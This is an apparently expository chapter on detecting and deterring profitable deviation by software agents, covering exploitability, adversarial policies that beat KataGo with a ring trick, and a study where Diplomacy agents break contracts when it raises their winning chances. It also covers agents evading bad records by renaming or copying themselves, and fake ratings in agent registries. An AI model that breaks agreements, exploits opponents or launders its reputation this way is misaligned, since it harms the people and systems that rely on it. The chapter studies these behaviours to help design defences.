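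The effect on another lower bound is less clear. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) dropped the requirement of a good total payoff and showed that, for some fixed ε, finding any ε-equilibrium takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps. This result assumes "ETH for PPAD", which is roughly the conjecture that the street puzzle takes exponential time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) uses a related conjecture, that finding a near-equilibrium in networks with $m$ players on each side takes $2^{\tilde{\Omega}(m)}$ steps. The tilde means the exponent may be smaller than $m$ by logarithmic factors. OpenAI's algorithm saves only a factor of that size, so its speed alone does not contradict the conjecture, though it is a reason to trust such conjectures less.

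*Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) conjectured that finding an approximate equilibrium stays PPAD-complete even if a few players may have large deviation gains, as long as everyone else's are small. OpenAI proved this in September 2026, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it as a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD. A designer therefore can't make the search easy by allowing a few agents to have large gains.

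None of this changes what a computer can do today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

### One deviator in a sequential system

A payoff table is quick to check only if it is small enough to write down. Twenty agents with ten options each have $10^{20}$ combinations, and an agent that acts every hour needs a plan for every sequence of events. For systems that run over time, the analyst can simplify the problem because the deviation gain is measured with every other agent's strategy fixed. The other agents are then part of the deviator's environment, so finding a best response means solving a Markov decision process, which has one decision-maker, a set of states, and known probabilities of moving between states after each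 action.

Suppose the shared queue runs for 24 hours a day and the other company's agent always complies. An hour of complying pays 3 and an hour of over-requesting pays 5. The scheduler flags an agent that over-requests and gives it nothing in the next hour, after which the flag lapses. All flags also lapse at midnight. The analyst starts with the last hour and works backwards:

| Hours left | Best total without a flag | Best total with a flag | Best action without a flag |
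|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | Over-request |
| 2 | max(3 + 5, 5 + 0) = 8 | 0 + 5 = 5 | Comply |
| 3 | max(3 + 8, 5 + 5) = 11 | 0 + 8 = 8 | Comply |
| 24 | 74 | 71 | Comply |

Full compliance earns 72, so the deviation gain is 2 a day, which the agent gets by over-requesting just before midnight. The calculation needs 48 entries, whereas trying every sequence of requests would mean comparing almost 17 million of them. A quick trial could easily miss the gain. For example, an agent that over-requests in the first hour and then complies earns 71, which makes the rule look sound. Keeping flags past midnight would remove the gain, because an over-request would then always earn 5 over two hours, compared with 6 for complying.

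The state has to include everything that affects what happens next. If the other agent remembers the last three requests it saw, those requests are part of the state, and the number of states grows with the other agent's memory. If the deviator can't see part of the state, such as the other company's backlog, it has to act on probabilities, and an exact solution soon takes too much computation. The other agents must also stay fixed. An agent that is still learning may change its behavior in response to the deviator, and the calculation then applies only to the system as it was before the change.

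### Exploitability

Exploitability combines the deviation gains of all the agents into one number. A common version adds them up:

$$E(s) = \sum_i g_i(s)$$

Some researchers divide this sum by the number of agents, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Either version is zero exactly when $s$ is a Nash equilibrium. In the original queue, the sum is 4 when both agents comply, 1 when only one does, and 0 when both over-request, even though over-requesting by both is the worst outcome for the two companies together. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built from language models, defines deviation gain in the same way and recommends reducing it while improving the collective objective.

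The deviation gain is easiest to interpret when two agents have exactly opposed interests. If a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%. The player loses 0.1 points per game on average, whereas someone who picks all three moves equally often would break even on average. If both players use the 40/30/30 mixture, the average deviation gain is also 0.1. Poker researchers use this measure because a program can beat other programs and still be easy to beat. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues published a strategy for two-player, fixed-bet Texas hold'em and computed its exact best response. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand on average.

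In a system with many agents, the average gain from deviating can be small even when one agent could gain a lot. If 99 agents have nothing to gain and one could gain 2, the average is 0.02. An analyst should also report the largest gain, because it is the smallest ε for which the strategies form an ε-equilibrium.

### Goals written in logic

Sometimes the designer cares less about the size of a payoff than about whether something ever happens, such as two robots entering the same corridor. Ordinary formal verification checks whether such a property holds in every possible run of a system. Rational verification, developed by Michael Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and others, considers only the runs that can arise when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Each agent has a goal written as a formula of temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "again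 and again". An agent gains by deviating only if its goal would otherwise fail and the deviation achieves it.

The two main questions about a property φ are whether it holds in at least one equilibrium (E-Nash) and whether it holds in all of them (A-Nash). A yes to E-Nash may be enough for an operator who can steer the agents towards a particular equilibrium, but other operators need a yes to A-Nash. A program that answers one question can also be used to answer the other, because φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when no equilibrium violates it.

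Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, in *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, describe an example where three agents share a region that only one may enter at a time. They pass a token round a ring, and only its holder may enter. An agent inside may stay as long as it likes, but must pass the token on when it leaves. These rules ensure that two agents are never inside together but allow one to stay forever, so ordinary verification would show that the others may never get a turn.

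Gao and colleagues give each agent the goal of being without the token again and again. An agent can always achieve this by leaving the region and passing the token on, whatever the others do. In an equilibrium, no agent misses a goal it could have achieved, so no agent keeps the token forever. The token therefore keeps circulating, so the answer to A-Nash is yes for the property "every agent gets the token again and again".

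The answer depends on the agents' goals, even when the rules stay the same. If each agent instead wants to enter the region at some point and never leave, the first agent with a chance to enter can guarantee that it achieves this. In every equilibrium, that agent ends up inside permanently and the other two are locked out. A designer who guessed the goals wrongly would certify a system that fails.

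Computing these answers automatically takes a lot of computation. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026), an Oxford thesis, summarises the known results. In iterated Boolean games, where each agent sets some true-or-false variables in every round, checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete, so their worst-case time grows like $2^{2^n}$ with input size $n$, a number that already has 309 digits at $n = 10$. Checking an equilibrium is therefore easier than finding one here too, although both are hard.

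E-Nash is easier when the formulas are restricted. According to Hyland's summary, it drops to NP-complete when agents maximise their long-run average payoff and the property has the form "if these conditions keep recurring, so do those". If the agents' goals also have that form, the explosive growth in computation depends on a limited feature of the system, not on its full size. Without such restrictions, the problem is still 2EXPTIME-complete if the analyst allows for group deviations by replacing Nash equilibrium with the core, which excludes outcomes that a group could abandon with a guaranteed improvement for each member. But if agents care about average payoffs and may use random strategies with unlimited memory, no algorithm can always decide whether an equilibrium exists with payoffs in a given range.

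The available tools need a compact and exact model of every agent. Gao and colleagues describe agents in a modelling language that engineers already use for verification, and show how to analyse them with an existing program, MCMAS. Such a language can describe a token-passing protocol, but it can describe a neural network with billions of parameters only in drastically simplified form.

### Trained deviators

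When a system is too large to solve exactly, an analyst can train an agent to look for a profitable deviation. Reinforcement learning trains this agent to increase its own payoff, while the other agents' prescribed strategies stay fixed. The analyst then runs the trained agent in fresh simulations and compares its average payoff with that of an agent that follows the prescribed strategy. Researchers have used this method on several systems, including negotiating agents in the board game Diplomacy.

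If $\hat{s}_i$ is the strategy that training found, then, apart from sampling error,

$$u_i(\hat{s}_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \le g_i(s)$$

Like the live test of BitTyrant, training therefore gives only a lower bound on the gain from deviating. If the trained agent gains 2, the best deviation gains at least 2, and the analyst doesn't have to explain how the agent found its deviation. If the agent gains nothing, either no profitable deviation exists or training missed it. In the 24-hour queue, an agent that tries over-requesting at random hours will nearly always lose by it, and may stop trying before it discovers that it can gain by over-requesting in the last hour.

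The analyst can make a negative result more informative by repeating the training from different starting points and with different algorithms. The analyst can also test the method by planting a loophole of known size. If training can't find a planted gain of 2, its failure to find any other gain is weak evidence that no other gain exists. Giving the deviator the other agents' code also helps, and is realistic if real deviators could get it.

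An upper bound requires a different approach, such as giving the deviator information it would not really have, which can make the problem easy enough to solve exactly. The deviator can earn at least as much with the extra information as without it. In the auction for a spare machine, a company with a value of 8 bids 4 and expects a profit of 3.2. If it could see the other bid, which is spread evenly between 0 and 5, it would always bid just above it and make 5.5 on average. Its deviation gain is therefore at most 2.3. The true gain is zero, because its bid is already a best response, so the bound is correct but loose.

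### The adversaries that beat Go programs

Even when a Go program appears almost unbeatable, an opponent may be able to gain a lot by changing its strategy. KataGo, an open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Researchers hope that this kind of training will approach an equilibrium in two-player games with opposed interests. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested how close KataGo had come. They kept KataGo fixed and trained an adversary only to beat it, letting the adversary use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

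The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. A copy of KataGo would win about half, so the deviation gain, measured in winning probability, was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. Human amateurs could beat the adversary. It beat KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to defend as the adversary surrounded it. People could learn the trick and use it without a computer, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

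Ordinary matches had not revealed the weakness because good players have no reason to play that way against each other. A program can earn a high rating by beating the opponents it meets and still be exploitable, because exploitability depends on the opponent that would do best against it. Finding that opponent required a search aimed at this one program.

In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. The most obvious was to train the program on the attack. Another alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo to resist them, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs withstood known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

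A designer should train a new deviator after every fix. A queue operator who blocks over-requesting at midnight and then reruns the old deviator will measure a gain of zero, because that agent learned only to over-request at midnight. The experiments also give reason for some caution about other systems. Go has fixed rules, complete information and a clear winner, so it should be one of the easier settings in which to remove such weaknesses.

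### Tables filled by simulation

A trained deviator shows that agents have a reason to leave the prescribed behaviour, but not where they would go next. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Michael Wellman and his colleagues developed, addresses this by building a small game out of simulations:

1. Choose a few candidate strategies, including the prescribed one.
2. Simulate every combination of them many times and enter the average payoffs in a table.
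3. Find the equilibria of the table.
4. Train a best response to an equilibrium, and if it earns more than the strategies in the table, add it and repeat.

Lanctot and colleagues combined this loop with deep reinforcement learning in 2017 and called the method policy-space response oracles. The table stays manageable if the agents are interchangeable, because only the number of agents using each strategy matters. For ten agents with three strategies, this reduces the number of combinations from 59,049 to 66.

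Take the queue with a charge of 3 for inflated requests, and add a third strategy, "split", in which a company registers a second agent under another name. The second account costs something to run, so splitting gains only a little. The results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2, because some hours are busier than others. After 100 runs of each combination, an analyst might get the following averages for a company's own payoff, with the true values in brackets:

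| Own strategy | Other complies | Other over-requests | Other splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3.11 (3.0) | 0.14 (0.0) | 1.92 (2.0) |
| Over-request | 1.86 (2.0) | −2.09 (−2.0) | 1.15 (1.0) |
| Split | 3.06 (3.2) | 0.42 (0.5) | 2.55 (2.4) |

In the true values, splitting is better than complying whatever the other company does, so the only equilibrium is for both to split, which leaves each with 2.4 instead of 3. The measured averages make mutual compliance appear to be an equilibrium as well, because a company that switched to splitting would lose 0.05. From these averages, the analyst might wrongly conclude that the operator only has to recommend compliance, as with the new format in the stag hunt.

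The error comes from comparing two noisy averages. Each has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$, and they are independent, so their difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$. The measured gain of −0.05 therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.60 to 0.50, which includes the true gain of 0.2. With 100 runs, splitting will look no better than complying about 24% of the time, and it will look statistically significantly better only about 10% of the time. The table supports the claim that the gain from splitting is probably below 0.5, but it does not rule out a gain.

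To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2, the analyst needs about 1,570 runs of each combination. Pairing the runs reduces this number. If the simulator tests both strategies on the same sequence of jobs, busy hours affect both results alike and largely cancel out in the difference. With a correlation of 0.9 between the paired results, about 160 runs of each combination are enough. The analyst should decide in advance what size of gain would matter and choose the number of runs accordingly.

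Once the table shows that both companies will split, the analyst trains a best response to splitting. If that response is to register three accounts, the analyst adds a fourth row and column to the table and simulates the seven new combinations. The analyst repeats this process until training finds no better response, so the result is only as reliable as the training.

Noise can also make a strategy appear to gain when it does not, and this problem gets worse as the table grows. Suppose 20 alternative strategies all earn exactly as much as complying. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the best of them will appear to gain about 0.37 on average, because the analyst has picked the highest of 20 noisy estimates. Rerunning the apparent winner with new random numbers and a new measurement of compliance removes this bias.

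## Deterring deviation in repeated dealings

A company that over-requests in the shared queue gains 2 in that hour. But if the two companies share the cluster every hour, the other can respond, and the first may lose more than 2 in later hours.

### Permanent retaliation

Under permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger, both agents comply until one over-requests, and then both over-request forever. Comparing a gain now with losses later requires multiplying the next hour's payoff by the discount factor δ, the payoff of the hour after that by δ², and so on. The discount factor can represent impatience or the chance that the dealings continue. If the arrangement has a 10% chance of ending after each hour, δ is 0.9.

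Complying forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Over-requesting brings 5 now and 1 in every later hour. Compliance is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

The numerator is the immediate gain, and the denominator is the drop from the hour of deviation to the hours of retaliation.

| Discount factor | Value of complying | Value of over-requesting | Deviation gain |
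|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 0 |

Slow detection raises the discount factor needed to deter deviation. If the other company takes $k$ hours to respond, the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge 0.5$, so at a discount factor of 0.9 retaliation still deters deviation after six hours but not after seven.

No harsher threat is available, because an agent that over-requests gets at least 1 whatever the other does. So nothing can keep both companies complying every hour if the discount factor is below 0.5. They can still do better than constant over-requesting by taking turns, with one over-requesting while the other complies, and permanent retaliation if either breaks the pattern. At a discount factor of 0.4, the company whose turn it is to comply expects 2.38 from keeping to the pattern and 1.67 from breaking it. Turn-taking works at any discount factor of at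 least 0.25.

### Checking one departure at a time

The table compares compliance with only one kind of deviation, and an agent has endless others, such as over-requesting every third hour. The one-shot deviation principle makes it unnecessary to check them all. When payoffs are discounted and everyone can see all actions, a set of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if there is no point the game could reach where an agent gains by deviating once and then returning to its prescribed strategy.

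To see why, suppose an agent gains from a longer deviation. Either the last departure in it benefits the agent by itself, or the agent loses nothing by dropping it. Repeating this step must eventually find a single departure that benefits the agent. A deviation that never ends can be cut off far enough in the future that discounting makes the remaining payoffs too small to matter.

Permanent retaliation needs to be checked in only two cases. Before anyone has over-requested, no agent gains by deviating if the condition above holds. After someone has over-requested, an agent that complies for an hour gets 0 instead of 1 and doesn't affect later play, so it doesn't gain either. The strategy is therefore subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 0.5.

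Tit for tat does worse on this test. It complies in the first hour and then copies whatever the other agent did last. If B over-requests once, A over-requests in the next hour while B complies, then they swap roles, and they keep alternating forever. At a discount factor of 0.9, A's payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on are worth 26.3. If A instead ignores B's over-request, both comply from then on and A's payoffs are worth 30. Tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium in the queue once δ reaches two thirds, but it relies on a punishment that A would do better not to carry out.

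### The folk theorem

An agent's minimum guaranteed payoff, or minimax payoff, is the lowest level to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can:

$$\underline{v}_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

In the queue it is 1. The folk theorem concerns games that repeat without a fixed end. If the agents could get a given set of average payoffs by mixing the outcomes of the one-round game, and every agent gets more than its minimum, then some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives them exactly those average payoffs, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

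Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that the folk theorem also holds for subgame perfect equilibria. It always holds with two agents, but with three or more, their proof requires that the agents' payoffs can vary independently of each other.

The theorem gives weak design guidance because it supports bad outcomes as readily as good ones. Suppose company A over-requests in a random 60% of hours while B complies in all of them, and any disobedience sets off permanent retaliation. A averages 4.2 an hour and B averages 1.2. B accepts this if its discount factor is at least 0.91, since rebelling would leave it with 1 an hour. It is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor, for both companies to over-request all the time. Sellers can use the same kind of threat to keep prices high for their customers by answering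 every price cut with a price war, as some pricing algorithms have learned to do.

Repetition thus makes compliance a possible equilibrium but does not make it likely. The designer still has to get the agents to expect that equilibrium, for instance by shipping every agent with the equilibrium strategy as its default.

### When punishing hurts the punisher

In a single round, the operator who threatened to expel an over-requesting company did better by tolerating it, with a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Repetition can make a threat to punish credible. Suppose the operator suspends an offender for one round, after which the company complies again and the operator gets 4 a round. If the operator tolerates an offence, the company over-requests from then on and the operator gets 2 a round. Suspending is worth 1 + 4δ/(1 − δ) and tolerating is worth 2/(1 − δ), so the operator carries out the threat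 if δ is at least one third.

In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, an agent who punishes loses 2 a round while the offender gets 0. Deterring leniency by threatening the punisher with a longer punishment requires a still longer threat against whoever must impose that one, and so on. With discounting, this chain fails because distant rounds count for too little. Their solution for two agents is for both to punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and restart the count if either stops early, so that leniency only delays the return to normal play.

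With more agents, they reward the punishers afterwards with slightly higher payoffs. That is impossible in a team whose members all receive the same payoff. In their example, three agents each choose between two options, and all get 1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they get 0 as well, and nobody can compensate them without also compensating the offender. As a result, no subgame perfect equilibrium gives the agents less than 1/4 on average, although their minimum payoff is 0.

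### A known last round

If the companies' contract ends at a fixed hour, neither can be punished later for over-requesting in the last hour, so both do it. Nothing they do in the hour before can change that, so both over-request then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier hour. The only equilibrium outcome is constant over-requesting, however patient the companies are.

A designer can avoid this by making the number of rounds uncertain. The argument also fails if the one-round game has several equilibria, as the stag hunt does, because the agents can then threaten to play the worse one at the end if anyone deviates.

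Even with a fixed end, a little doubt about the other agent is enough to sustain compliance for most of the contract. Suppose each company thinks there is a 10% chance that the other's agent follows permanent retaliation mechanically, even in the last hour. With $n$ hours left and no discounting, a company that over-requests can get at most 5 + ($n$ − 1). If it follows permanent retaliation itself, it gets 3$n$ against a mechanical agent and at least $n$ − 1 against any other. Following permanent retaliation therefore has the higher expected payoff as long as at least 25 hours remain. If the chance is only 1%, at least 250 hours must remain. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a general result of this kind, but it has the same weakness as the folk theorem, because different assumptions about how the mechanical agent behaves support different outcomes, including bad ones.

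### False alarms

So far, every agent has known exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that the companies rely on an hourly report from the scheduler, which catches every inflated request but also raises a false alarm in a share $q$ of the hours in which both complied. Under permanent retaliation, cooperation survives each hour with probability 1 − $q$, and the condition for compliance becomes

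$$\delta(1-q) \ge 0.5$$

A false-alarm rate of 1% raises the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.505, but at a discount factor of 0.99 it cuts the average payoff from 3 to about 2. The first false alarm comes after 100 hours on average, and from then on both companies get 1 an hour.

A shorter punishment recovers most of the loss:

| Response to an alarm (δ = 0.99, $q$ = 1%) | Deters over-requesting? | Average payoff |
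|---|---|---|
| Both over-request for 1 hour | No | – |
| Both over-request for 2 hours | Yes | 2.96 |
| Both over-request for 10 hours | Yes | 2.83 |
| Both over-request for good | Yes | 2.01 |

A one-hour punishment is slightly too short to deter deviation, because a loss of 2 an hour later matters slightly less than a gain of 2 now. The best punishment is the shortest one that deters, plus some margin for errors in the estimates.

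Missed offences raise the threshold more. If the scheduler raises no false alarms but catches only a share $d$ of inflated requests, permanent retaliation deters them when δ is at least 1/(1 + $d$). This threshold is 0.67 if the scheduler catches half of them and 0.91 if it catches a tenth.

Errors also lower payoffs when the agents have no common report and each reacts to what it sees. Suppose two agents play tit for tat and each occasionally makes the wrong move. One slip starts the alternating retaliation described above, and a second may turn it into constant over-requesting. In the long run, the four combinations of moves are equally common, however rare the slips are, so the average payoff is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

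### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Entrants submitted programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the queue. Tit for tat beat 13 other entries in the first tournament and won the second in a field of 63.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which behaves much like tit for tat but has ways of breaking out of mutual retaliation, won another 31%. When the researchers flipped 1% of moves at random, the cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. In a field of 272 strategies,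 many of them newer, no original entry came higher than sixteenth. The 1980 field was unusually favorable to tit for tat because entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many designed their programs to cooperate with it.

A tournament result depends on who enters. According to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), a team of entries from Southampton University, rather than a strategy based on reciprocity, won an anniversary tournament in 2004. A company that registers many agents in an open system could try the same thing.

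*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that no strategy wins universally because every equilibrium of the game can be invaded in two steps. A harmless strategy spreads first, which then allows a harmful one to spread. Suppose everyone in the queue plays tit for tat with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that always complies does exactly as well as the rest, so its share of the population can grow by chance. An agent that always over-requests gets 14 against tit for tat but 50 against an unconditional complier, while everyone else gets 30. Over-requesting therefore becomes the better strategy once more than 44% of the population has stopped retaliating. In simulations, populations keep cycling between cooperation and defection for this reason. An operator should periodically test whether agents still retaliate, because the logs look the same either way while everyone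 complies.

### Partners who change

If two agents never meet again, the victim of a deviation cannot retaliate, so other agents have to punish the deviator. This requires a record of who did what. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a large population whose members meet in random pairs each round. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner gets −1. After every round, a share α of the members leaves and newcomers replace them, so 1 − α serves as the discount factor.

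If names are permanent and the record is public, members can sustain full cooperation when no one makes errors by defecting for one round against anyone who misbehaved in the last round. If members slip with a small probability ε, their average payoff is still at least 1 − 2ε. Free name changes ruin the scheme, because a defector can come back the next round as a newcomer. Having everyone defect forever after any offence would remove the advantage of a new name, but if members make errors, the first slip ends cooperation for all.

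What does work is to make newcomers pay their dues. A newcomer cooperates with an established member, who defects against it some of the time. The dues have to make a fresh start cost at least the 1 that a defector gains. In a large population with few errors and α at 0.1, established members must exploit newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. The average payoff is then

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

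or about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better when the population is large and errors are rare. The loss falls on honest newcomers, whom nobody can tell from returning cheats.

An entry fee can keep poor people out, though it seems cleaner, because people differ in how much a fee hurts. Suppose α is 0.1 and wealthy members mind losing a unit of money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee must be at least 111 to deter the wealthy from deviating, but a poor member can expect to gain only 10 from a lifetime of cooperation and so will stay out.

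Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each community, using a cryptographic signature that keeps it from seeing which pseudonym it has certified. Members distrust anyone without such a certificate. Cheats can't start again under a new pseudonym, honest newcomers don't have to accept poor treatment until they earn trust, and nobody has to reveal their real name to other members.

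### Agents that can be copied or renamed

Software agents can take on new names even more easily. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep serving customers honestly or steal what they have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. In the model, a good reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also attracts larger sums, which are more tempting to steal.

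The faster an agent can rebuild its reputation under a new name, the less it has to gain from cheating to come out ahead. Suppose an agent earns 3 an hour, has a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, and would earn nothing for the first 20 hours under a new name. Cheating is then profitable if it brings in at least 54 more than an honest hour. If the agent can rebuild its reputation in five hours, an extra 15 is enough.

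Reputations are already cheap to buy under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries where AI agents obtain an identity and rate each other. Its contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities were placeholders and that ratings on all three blockchains studied were widely manipulated through multiple identities. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues showing that 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents, depending on the blockchain, had no ratings left once suspect reviewers were removed. The median fee for submitting a rating on BNB Chain was $0.0042, so a thousand fake ratings would cost about four dollars.

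Most proposed remedies tie the agent to something harder to replace. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests linking agents to an existing legal identity, which need not be publicly visible. In *SAGA* (2025), only users can register agents, and any copy an agent makes of itself inherits the original's identity and limits. An agent therefore can't get a clean record by copying itself, unless one person can sign up as several users. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses that gap by limiting each person to one root credential. Others can then see when many glowing reviews come from one person's agents, and disregard them.

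Other proposals still let an agent escape a bad record by changing its identity. *The Agent Economy* (2026) would attach permanent records of misbehaviour to an agent's identifier, but it also lets an agent generate an identifier as soon as it starts running. Unless something else links the new identifier to the old one, an agent can shed its record by generating another. The Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft standard that binds agents to internet domain names, so that a customer can verify which domain an agent belongs to. A cheat can still buy another domain.

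Retaliation also has to affect whoever chooses whether to deviate. If a company decides how its agent behaves, a record tied to the company is enough, even if the company replaces the agent every hour. An agent that chooses for itself and stops running after one job has a discount factor of zero, unless it cares about what happens to its principal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the link to a human principal "thin" identity and argues that giving agents their own incentives requires "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself. It proposes registering agents under a new kind of legal entity, the A-corp.

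It is unclear what would make two running programs the same agent. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying each copy to particular hardware. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes recognising agents partly by fingerprints of their algorithms and behaviour. That could expose a renamed agent, but different customers' agents might look alike if they run the same model, so one customer's cheating could damage honest customers' reputations.

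Standards bodies are still working on agent identity. NIST, the US standards institute, published a concept paper on it in February 2026 and received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). After the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for. An identifier that follows an agent everywhere could expose everything its owner does. Friedman and Resnick's certificates would limit this exposure by giving each person a separate pseudonym in each marketplace, but a cheat expelled from one marketplace could then start with a clean record in the next.

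## A worked test with agents that break agreements in Diplomacy

A few lines of algebra show when retaliation deters deviation in the shared queue. Most real systems are too complicated for that, so the designer has to build the agents, let some of them deviate, and measure what they gain. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). They gave agents a way to make agreements, added agents that broke them, built a defence, and then tuned a new deviator against that defence. The agents are now outdated, but a designer can follow the same steps for any system that runs in simulation.

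### The game and its contracts

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who command armies and fleets on a map of Europe before the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 provinces marked as supply centres. All players reveal their moves at the same time. If two units of equal strength try to enter the same province, neither gets in. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives an example in which a red unit and a blue unit both try to enter Paris, and the red one succeeds only because a third unit supports it. The supporting unit can belong to another player, which gives players a reason to make deals. They negotiate before each round of moves, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

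Kramár and colleagues replaced conversation with contracts. A contract restricts what two players may do in the next turn, and a player who makes a move outside those limits breaks it. For example, Red must move a unit from Piedmont to Marseilles and keep another out of Burgundy, while Green must move a unit from Brest to Gascony.

The agents used two kinds of contract, in separate experiments. A peace contract bars each player from attacking the other's units or entering the other's supply centres, and takes effect if both propose it. A full-move contract fixes every move both players will make. Each agent proposes one full-move contract to every other agent, then chooses a single contract from those it has made or received. The contract takes effect only if both parties choose it, so an agent offered a one-sided deal will probably choose a contract with someone else.

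The test started with existing agents that played without communicating. They had learned to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Each agent uses one neural network to generate plausible moves and another to estimate each player's chance of winning from a given position. The players together have at least $10^{21}$ legal combinations of moves per turn, so an agent can't compute an exact best response. It samples some candidate moves, simulates what the others might do, and picks the candidate that gives it the highest average chance of winning.

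The agents also use simulation to evaluate contracts. An agent proposes peace if it estimates that the contract would raise its chance of winning. For full-move contracts, it looks for the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postmen used the same rule to divide their letters.

### Negotiators against silent agents

Kramár and colleagues first checked that making agreements helped agents win. They filled the seven seats with different mixtures of silent agents and negotiators, and played 10,000 games with each mixture. Both types used the same networks, but only negotiators could make contracts, which they always kept. Negotiators using full-move contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and those using peace contracts won up to 1.56 times as often. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game, because each had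 more possible partners.

### Agents that break their contracts

The next experiments dropped the assumption that agents keep their word. A simple deviator negotiates like the others, then picks its move as if it had signed nothing. A conditional deviator assumes that its partner will comply with the contract. It compares its best move that keeps the contract with its best move that breaks it, and breaks the contract if doing so gives it a higher estimated chance of winning. This approximates a best response, but only for one turn at a time.

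Even simple deviators clearly beat the negotiators, and conditional deviators won two to three times as often. If every game has one winner and seats are assigned at random, seven identical negotiators each win 14.3% of games. A lone deviator that wins twice as often as each of its six opponents wins 25%, and one that wins three times as often wins 33%. The deviation gain is therefore between 11 and 19 percentage points.

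### Cutting contact and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues then built two kinds of defensive agent. Both behave like ordinary negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them, so they keep the benefits of cooperating with each other. After a breach, one kind refuses all further contracts with the deviator for the rest of the game. The other kind, the sanctioning agent, continues the game with a new objective:

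$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

Here $V_i$ is the agent's own estimated chance of winning, $V_j$ is the deviator's, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to lowering the deviator's chance. The experiments used α = 1. Suppose one move would leave the sanctioning agent with a 20% chance of winning and the deviator with 25%, and another would leave them with 17% and 15%. An ordinary negotiator picks the first move. The sanctioning agent scores the moves at −5 and +2 and picks the second, which lowers its own chance by 3 points and the deviator's by 10.

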